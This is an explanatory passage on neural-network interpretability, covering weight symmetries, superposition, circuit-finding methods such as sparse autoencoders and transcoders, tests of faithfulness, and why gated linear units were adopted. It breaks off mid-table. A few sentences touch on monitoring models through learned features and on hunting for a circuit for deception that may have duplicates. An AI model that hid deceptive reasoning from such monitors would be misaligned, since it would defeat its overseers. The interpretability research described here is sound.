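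Even a full set of weights may not yield a single explanation of how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then searched exhaustively for explanations of its behaviour. They found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the network's units and connections, that reproduced this behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways. Méloux and colleagues point out that people could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network, but people who want to know how it really works will need stricter criteria.

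### Different weights, identical outputs

Networks 1 and 2 are different functions that agree on a test. Two networks can also have different weights and give the same output for every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to weights that don't affect a network's function.

One way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to reorder the hidden units in a layer, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them. Ten units can be arranged in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, so a network with three hidden layers of ten units has about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ equivalent orderings.

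Reordering does no harm to a person who studies one network, since it only changes which unit is number 7. It causes trouble when people compare or combine networks. Take network 1 and a copy with its two hidden units exchanged, and average their weights position by position. The incoming weights are still all 1, but both constants become −0.5 and both outgoing weights become (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The averaged network computes

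y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),

which gives −0.5 for (1, 0) and −1.5 for (1, 1). The average of two perfect networks gets three of the four cases wrong. Researchers who want to merge networks therefore try to match up their units first.

Rescaling is worse for anyone who reads single weights. Multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The second unit of network 1 then contributes

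−0.2·ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

instead of −2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the input (1, 1), that is −0.2 × 10 = −2, exactly as before. It works for any positive multiplier, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). The outgoing weight was the largest in the network and is now the smallest, so the size of a weight can't be a measure of its importance. The unit's activation has also risen from 1 to 10, so a strong response means little by itself.

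Some combinations of weights do stay the same. The product of an incoming and an outgoing weight is still −2, and the unit still switches on when x₁ + x₂ passes 1. A reader can use these, but they are properties of the whole unit.

In practice the scale is not completely arbitrary (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*). Many developers train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which tends to balance a unit's incoming weights against its outgoing ones. The second unit of network 1 has a sum of squares of 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, and its rescaled version has 300.04, so the penalty is much smaller for the original. Without the penalty, training in very small steps preserves the difference between the incoming and outgoing sums of squares, so a unit's scale depends partly on its random starting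 weights.

Deng and colleagues also calculated how many of a network's parameters this freedom makes redundant. Each hidden ReLU unit has one free scale, so by their measure the nine parameters of network 1 amount to seven. In larger networks the redundant share is small. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights but only 1,000 free scales. Even so, any of those weights can be changed without affecting the outputs, as long as the right other parameters change with it.

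There could be further symmetries that nobody has noticed. In September 2026, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* still described whether any exist, and how many, as open questions. For ReLU networks, Deng and colleagues have since proved that reordering and positive rescaling, alone or combined, are the only sufficiently regular rules that preserve the function whatever the weights are. Particular networks may allow other changes that preserve the function. For example, if a unit never switches on, its outgoing weight can be any number.

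Rescaling would change the output of a network that uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a tanh unit's constant and all the weights into and out of it leaves the output unchanged. Even the sign of a single weight in such a network is therefore arbitrary.

Where no activation function acts on numbers separately, they can be mixed together without changing what the network computes. Suppose a language model stores each word as two numbers, a and b, and a unit in the next layer computes 3a + b. The model could instead store c = a + b and d = a − b, and the unit could compute 2c + d, which equals 3a + b. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of change to argue that there is no reason to expect a single number in a word's representation to mean anything. Zhao and colleagues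 describe similar freedom inside attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. A ReLU prevents such mixing because it acts on each unit separately. This makes it more plausible that a single unit has a meaning, but often it doesn't have just one.

### Units with several meanings

The simplest way to store concepts would be to give each its own unit. Neuroscientists call an imagined brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother a "grandmother cell". The idea began as a joke, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). A real neuron became known as the Jennifer Aniston neuron because it responded to pictures of the actress, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

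In a distributed representation, each concept corresponds to a pattern across several units, and each unit belongs to several of these patterns. Suppose two units take the values (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a car. The first unit responds equally to both, so its value doesn't show which is present. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for each of them. Elhage and colleagues found some units in image networks that match a single feature, such as a curve, but report that such units seem rare in large language models.

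A network may also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours stored in two units. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the directions are 120° apart. To read off a colour, the network multiplies each unit's value by the corresponding number in that colour's direction and adds the two results.

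| Colours present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a ReLU then replaces the negative readings with zero, a single colour is recovered exactly. When two colours are present, each is recovered at half strength, though both can still be identified. When all three are present, they cancel out and give the same readings as no colour at all. The scheme therefore works only if few features are present at once.

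It also makes the weights ambiguous. The unit that reads off green and the unit that reads off blue both have a weight of −0.5 from unit 1, so a person who looked at one of these connections alone couldn't tell which colour it helped to detect.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so with directions of length 1, each present feature adds 0.31 to the readings of its neighbours. This interference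 remains unless the network subtracts a constant to remove it.

More units make room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units. But only a limited number of features can be present together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for d units and n well-spread features, a ReLU read-out can identify almost all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n features. For 1,000 units and 100,000 features, that is about 87, although the theorem gives the limit only up to a constant factor. To guarantee the right answer for every combination, even in the best-spread arrangements, the number has to be nearer √d, or about 32.

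These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far theirs apply to real networks. Barez and colleagues say superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units are common in those models, but they could have another cause. In the dog and car example, there were as many units as concepts, and both units were still involved in both concepts. Methods that recover features from activations find many that are easier to interpret than single units, but they can also do so where there is no superposition. For someone trying to read weights, the cause matters less than the result, which is that every weight attached to a unit with several meanings also has several meanings.

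### Many stories with about the same error

Even if every weight had a clear meaning, another equally accurate model might support a different explanation of the data. Breiman illustrated this problem, the Rashomon effect, with three possible five-variable equations of nearly equal error. The equations use fourteen variables in total, and only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another.

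He found the same instability in other models. By removing a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When researchers cut a logistic regression from 15 variables to four, a slight change in the data may well change which four they keep, and therefore which variables they conclude are important.

The 32 solutions from Breiman's 100 runs of a small neural network were minima, places where training settles because no small change to the weights reduces the error. They were probably different functions, like networks 1 and 2, rather than reordered copies of one another. Breiman didn't explain how he told them apart, but copies would have exactly the same test error, and he reported that the errors were only about equal and that each minimum gave a different picture of the data.

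One remedy he suggested is to combine many models. In a study of toxic chemicals that he cites, averaging many four-variable logistic regressions gave a more stable and significantly more accurate model than a single one. Neural networks can be combined in the same way by averaging their outputs. This avoids the problem with averaging weights, because the order of the hidden units doesn't affect the outputs. However, the combined model is harder to interpret than any of its members.

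### What is particular to networks

Linear models share some of these difficulties, since their weights also depend on which other inputs are present and there may be many rival models. But Breiman's regressions differed because they used different sets of five variables. Once the inputs are fixed, a linear regression normally has a single best set of coefficients. His 100 networks reached 32 different solutions even though they had the same inputs and the same data.

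A linear coefficient also has an arbitrary scale, since a risk of 2 points per year of age is the same as 20 points per decade. This is harmless because people chose the unit and can print it beside the number, just as they can reorder a table's columns safely when each column has a name. Hidden units have neither names nor units of measurement. Training can also produce hidden units that each mean several things at once, whereas a linear model's inputs do so only if somebody built them that way.

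Hidden layers cause much of this ambiguity even without an activation function. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 0.1 and then by 60. Zhao and colleagues show that with several hidden units and no activation function, the weights can change in even more ways without affecting the output than in a ReLU network, because the units can be mixed as well as rescaled. But this ambiguity is easy to remove, because multiplying the layers together gives an ordinary coefficient, 6 in the first example, which is the same for every equivalent version of the network.

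With a ReLU, this works only within a region of inputs that switch on the same units. In network 1, both inputs have a coefficient of 1 when their total is between 0 and 1, and −1 when it is above 1. These coefficients don't depend on how the hidden units are ordered or scaled, so a reader can interpret them within each region much like those of a linear regression. This gets harder as the number of regions grows. Ten hidden units have up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, and a hundred have up to about 10³⁰, each with its own set of coefficients.

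## Finding interpretable parts inside a network and checking them

Single weights rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers look for meaning in larger parts of a network. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. It mainly studies the features a network represents and the circuits that compute with them.

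### From a behaviour to a tested hypothesis

Suppose a language model writes computer code, and researchers want to know how it closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They might go through these steps:

1. Choose the behaviour and a measure of it, such as how often the model picks the right mark in 1,000 snippets of code.
2. Look for candidate features, such as units that respond differently to single and double marks.
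3. Trace the connections that lead from these features to the output.
4. State a hypothesis, for example that one unit records the type of the opening mark and a later part copies this record to the end of the text.
5. Intervene, by disabling the parts or by giving them the values they had for a different snippet.
6. Measure how much of the behaviour the proposed circuit accounts for.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a similar procedure as a cycle, because researchers have to revise the hypothesis or divide the network differently whenever an intervention gives the wrong result. Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part of the network that might carry it out.

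For the last step, suppose the whole model picks the right mark 90% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time. If researchers disable everything outside the circuit and the model is still right 84% of the time, the circuit alone accounts for (84 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 85% of the model's advantage over guessing. They should also test the model with only the circuit disabled. If it is then right 62% of the time, it has kept 30% of its advantage, so the rest of the model can partly do the task without the circuit.

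The result can depend on how researchers disable a part. In network 1, the small network that computes exclusive-or, setting the second hidden unit to zero changes only the output for (1, 1), from 0 to 2. That fits the idea that the unit detects when both inputs are 1. But freezing the unit at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All four are wrong, which makes the unit's role harder to see. In larger networks many researchers still prefer the average, because a unit may rarely be zero.

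### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) present one of the most complete analyses of a neural network so far. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A transformer, the design behind most language models, combines attention with layers of ordinary hidden units. This one had one layer of each, with 512 hidden units, and it learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

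A clock does the same sort of addition with 12 in place of 113. Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock. In angles, 240° + 210° = 450°, which is one full turn and another 90°, where the 3 is. The network also adds by rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers using a formula from school trigonometry,

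cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score of 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

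The researchers first noticed that the network's weights and activations varied in regular waves. They found that 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a simple formula with only one of the five frequencies. This evidence supported their hypothesis, but the waves might have been a by-product of some other method, so they tested it by intervening on the network. If the hypothesis is right, the output depends on ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency.

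| Change to the network | Loss on test pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the ten directions improved performance slightly, which suggests that the rest of the layer was contributing noise. The results were broadly similar with other network depths, other primes in place of 113 and other amounts of training data.

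The analysis also explained why the network's test accuracy improved suddenly late in training. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. By measuring the five frequencies separately, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, while the test loss was still flat. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. However, the researchers could not have predicted when it would come.

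They also warned that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models have many more circuits. Another difficulty is that different networks may learn different algorithms. Sawant and Krejčí say that the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed if similar networks did not develop similar circuits. Yet *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and others, who found that even for modular addition, some networks learn an algorithm nicknamed "pizza" rather than the "clock", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

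### Sparse autoencoders

Waves are easy to recognize, but nobody has a list of the features that a language model might use. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It learns from the first network's activations, while the first network's weights stay fixed. Given an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f has many more entries than x, one for each candidate feature. Each column of D is the direction that stands for one feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the active features. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

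‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero, and λ sets its strength. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by scaling f down and D up.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours C. If the network stores one concept along C, then C is the right feature. But if it stores two separate concepts along A and B, which often occur together in these proportions, training still favours C, and researchers find a feature that the network never uses as a single concept. The objective rewards a short and accurate description of the activations, but it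 doesn't test how the network uses them.

By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. The same review lists several ways they fail. Some features are dead, meaning they never activate, and others are duplicates. Different random seeds can give different features for the same network. A general feature may also split into narrower ones or lose some of its cases to them. For example, a feature for cities might not respond to Paris because a separate Paris feature has absorbed that case, so someone using the city feature to monitor the model would miss mentions of Paris. The features also don't cover any part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

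Training a separate autoencoder may not always be worthwhile. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary hidden units describe its activations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used these units to trace circuits. Because of this result, anyone who proposes a new kind of feature should compare it with the network's existing units, even though a single unit may still have several meanings.

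### Tracing circuits through a replacement model

A list of features doesn't show how they affect one another. To find out, researchers can train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. Swapping all the layers of hidden units for transcoders gives a replacement model with more readable parts. For a given prompt, researchers then calculate how much each active feature adds to later ones. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to another feature adds 1 to it. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, one feature detects Michael Jordan, another detects sport, and the two together may activate a later feature for a discussion of basketball.

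This kind of circuit tracing has worked on commercial models and many kinds of behaviour. But it doesn't fully explain why attention connects particular words, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit.

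A more basic risk is that the replacement model reaches the same answer by a different route. Suppose the original model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A replacement model could learn a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and the traced circuit would then leave out Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Transcoders whose features can feed into several later layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step links, and the output still matched. The toy model can't show how often this happens in practice. Researchers can check a particular case by suppressing the representation of Texas in the original model. If the answer changes, the direct link alone can't explain it.

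### Splitting the weights into components

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations, while parameter decomposition splits its weights into components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for these components: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

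The two exclusive-or networks show why this can help, because their components make it easy to see how the networks differ. In network 1, all four weights into the hidden units are 1, and a single component accounts for them by adding the inputs and sending the sum to both units. In network 2, the four weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1. A single component again accounts for them, but it sends x₁ − x₂ to one unit and x₂ − x₁ to the other.

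Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied a version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 components, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. Only about 10,000 of these components mattered. The researchers call the approach more or less ready for larger models in a summary read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied a related method to models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the largest, it used 36,864 components, of which an average of 32 were active at a time, and trained them on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

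Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, caution that these components, like autoencoder features, may reflect the objective that produced them more than the model's own computation. One way to test this is to use the components. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project, the programmer retrained selected components of the 67-million-parameter model. Restricting the changes to a single component whose description mentioned only German improved the results at once, which is weak evidence that the component does what its description suggests.

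### Networks with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the training instead. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

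They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task well. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense networks with the same training loss.

One of the tasks was to close a string with the right quotation mark. The circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start, one unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers think they could have traced it without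 knowing the task. A circuit that counts nested brackets was far more entangled. The parts included in the simplified account of it had 283 connections, and the parts left out had more than 1,200 others.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of one person's work. They conclude that frontier models are unlikely ever to be built this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar test on a different task had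 a weaker effect.

### Testing whether an interpretation is right

A small circuit that looks sensible may still be a wrong account of what the network does. The circuits in the sparse models passed the two basic tests of intervention. They did their tasks when everything else was frozen at its average, and the models did badly when only the circuits were disabled. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments and found evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. This could happen if the search keeps any set of parts that gives the right answers, even one that does so only because the rest of the network is frozen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

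An account of a circuit passes a harder test when it predicts surprising failures. The bracket circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose it chooses two whenever the average is above 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the circuit closes it correctly. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the circuit should wrongly choose one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and it did, even when the whole model was running. Dense networks of similar ability made the same kind of mistake, which hints that they also use an average, though other methods could fail on long lists too.

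An explanation may also fit only the examples that suggested it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how often this happens with explanations of single weights. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule to describe those places, such as that the current word is "import" or "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule held. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it where the rule holds leaves an increase of only 0.00004, the rule has recovered 90% of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

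| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. On the original text, about one in eight of these weights in the dense models seemed to have an explanation, but hardly any of the explanations held up. The sparse models did much better, although most of their weights still had no reliable explanation. The ranking of the models is more informative than the exact rates, which changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

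Researchers should compare a proposed circuit with randomly chosen parts of the same size, because disabling enough of any network will damage it. They should also retrain the network with different random seeds and repeat the analysis, to see whether a finding applies to more than one network. Retraining only the autoencoder with different seeds shows whether a feature comes from the network or depends on the autoencoder's starting weights.

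### Attention design and concentrated circuits

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that the design of a model's attention was a better guide than its size to how hard its circuits are to find. Researchers have generally expected circuits to become harder to find as models grow. In the standard design, every attention head has its own queries, which determine what it looks for, and its own keys and values, which determine what it can find and copy. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

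Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. The tasks were to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, to continue a repeated sequence and to recall a fact. For each task, he disabled attention heads one by one until performance had fallen by 80%.

| Model | Parameters | Heads disabled: names | Heads disabled: repeated sequences | Heads disabled: facts |
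|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The facts column covers the facts that every model in a family knew. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper also gives a conflicting figure of eight heads. With either figure, the difference between the families is much larger than any consistent effect of model size.

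It is less clear that the grouped design makes models easier to understand. The families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts are not quite comparable either, because in the largest Qwen2.5 model 28 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive heads for both names and facts were in the first attention layer, where disabling them could disrupt every later layer. Disabling a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but a better control would be to disable the decisive head and test the model on unrelated tasks.

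### One behaviour, many circuits

Several different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small exclusive-or network. They also started from two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler logic gates, and searched the network for units whose values matched the intermediate steps, including when they intervened on those values. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so by this standard the network carried out both.

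As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer units idle, but did not bring it down to one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

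Some of these circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, so counting them all exaggerates the disagreement. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps are rival explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because several can be equally small, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject an explanation. For people who need to know which algorithm a network uses, they suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Large language models might have fewer rival explanations because they learn so many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who believes this has to demonstrate it.

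### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, in which researchers seek a complete account of the mechanism, from a pragmatic one, in which they judge interpretations by how well they help with particular safety tasks. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims, because the field still has no agreed standard. They also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence.

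The best argument for a complete account is that a partial one may miss the part that matters. For example, researchers who find and disable a circuit for deception can't be sure the model has no others. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in the hope that larger models contain the same kinds of circuit. But they accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Even if such descriptions exist, finding them by hand would be slow. At a day per circuit, 10,000 circuits would take one person about 40 working years, so a complete account would depend on automated methods, which would also need to be checked.

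Gao and colleagues' other proposal is to train a sparse model to match a frontier model only on a narrow, important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusing requests. This would take less compute, and people could judge the result by whether it helps them predict or change what the model does on those tasks.

Which aim is better depends partly on the claim researchers need to support. To show that a pneumonia network relies on a metal marker, they need to find one circuit and show that disabling it changes the diagnoses. Showing that the network relies only on the lungs would require them to account for everything else that affects its output. So far, they have come close to doing that only for very small networks, such as the one that adds on a circle.

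## Why an architecture is chosen and why it works

Methods for finding circuits start from a trained network. They can show how that network does its job, but not why its design does better than another, because that requires comparing networks. An explanation of the difference in performance has to hold across many training runs. It is easier to find out why the developers chose a design, provided that they recorded the candidates and honestly report how much they copied from the last successful model.

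The gated linear unit, a component of many current language models, is a good example because its history is publicly documented and researchers still disagree about why it works.

### A gate in the hidden layer

In an ordinary layer of hidden units, the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and applies an activation function φ. A gated layer has a second matrix P, and multiplies the two results together unit by unit:

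GLU(x) = (Px) ⊙ φ(Wx)

The symbol ⊙ means that two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry. φ(Wx) acts as a gate, with each entry setting how much of the matching entry of Px passes through.

As an example, a single gated unit might have weights (1, −1) in W and (0.5, 1) in P, with the ReLU as φ. For the input (2, 1), the gate is 2 − 1 = 1 and the other factor is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, so the output is 2. For the input (1, 2), the sum in the gate is 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the output is 0. Doubling the first input to (4, 2) doubles both factors and raises the output from 2 to 8, whereas the output of an ordinary ReLU unit without a constant term would only double.

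Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several such gates in the hidden layers of a transformer. A gated layer needs three matrices instead of the usual two, so he cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the network the same size. With 768 inputs, both kinds of layer have 768 × 3,072 × 2 = 768 × 2,048 × 3 ≈ 4.7 million weights and need the same amount of computation. The networks learned to fill in missing pieces of text.

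| Hidden layer | Held-out loss after 65,536 steps | Held-out loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.983 | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| Sigmoid gate (the original GLU) | 1.982 | 1.663 |
| ReLU gate | 1.953 | 1.645 |
| GELU gate (GEGLU) | 1.942 | 1.633 |
| Swish gate (SwiGLU) | 1.944 | 1.636 |

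GELU and Swish are smoother variants of the ReLU, and the sigmoid is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the loss is logarithmic, the fall from 1.677 to 1.633 means that the network gave the right answer a probability about 4.5% higher on average. The gain is small, but it required no extra parameters or computation and is unlikely to be due to chance. When Shazeer repeated the shorter runs, the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.010, compared with a gap of 0.055 between the ReLU layer and the best gated one.

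In the same table, replacing the ReLU with a smoother function did not help by the end of training, whereas a gate with no activation function produced about two-thirds of the best gate's gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence", and did not try to explain why multiplication should help.

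Developers adopted SwiGLU without waiting for a better explanation. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the language model families that use it, and notes that new models now inherit its shape by default. The developers of a recent model may therefore have chosen it partly because of a test from 2020 and partly out of habit.

### Comparing designs fairly

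Many other changes to the transformer looked good when their inventors tested them. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, put many of them into one codebase and trained them the same way, keeping either the number of parameters or the amount of computation about equal where they could. Only 15 of the 51 variants in the main comparison reached a lower final loss than the standard design. Five of these were gated layers, and eight of the other ten had more parameters than the standard design.

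GEGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.792. In a second set of experiments, which used a different method of representing word order, it lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.807, so the gain survived one change to the rest of the network. But Fedus and colleagues noticed that several of the successful changes had come from the codebase they were using. Gated layers had a similar advantage, since Shazeer's experiments used the same codebase and he helped carry out the retest. The later success of gated layers in other companies' models is better evidence that the gain does not depend on one codebase.

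An unfair comparison can easily create a gain of this size. Fedus and colleagues tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by testing 25 configurations. Only two beat their first attempt, but the best lowered the loss after 65,536 steps from 2.40 to 2.265. The standard transformer still had a lower loss, 2.182. Tuning reduced the loss by 0.135, more than twice the gain from a gate, so a researcher who tunes a new design carefully and leaves the old one at its default settings may be measuring the effect of the tuning. Both designs should get the same number of attempts. Fedus and colleagues prefer to keep the settings fixed, because they think a really useful change should not depend on them much. They also recommend testing a new design in several unrelated codebases and on many kinds of task, and reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated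 runs.

Developers should also train each design at more than one size, because the ranking can change as the networks grow. Suppose that at 10 million parameters, design A's loss is 1.00 above the lowest achievable value and design B's is 1.10 above it. If this excess falls by 20% for A and 25% for B each time the network becomes ten times larger, A is still better at 100 million parameters, but B is better at 1 billion, with an excess of about 0.62 compared with 0.64 for A.

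| Parameters | Excess loss, design A | Excess loss, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.00 | 1.10 |
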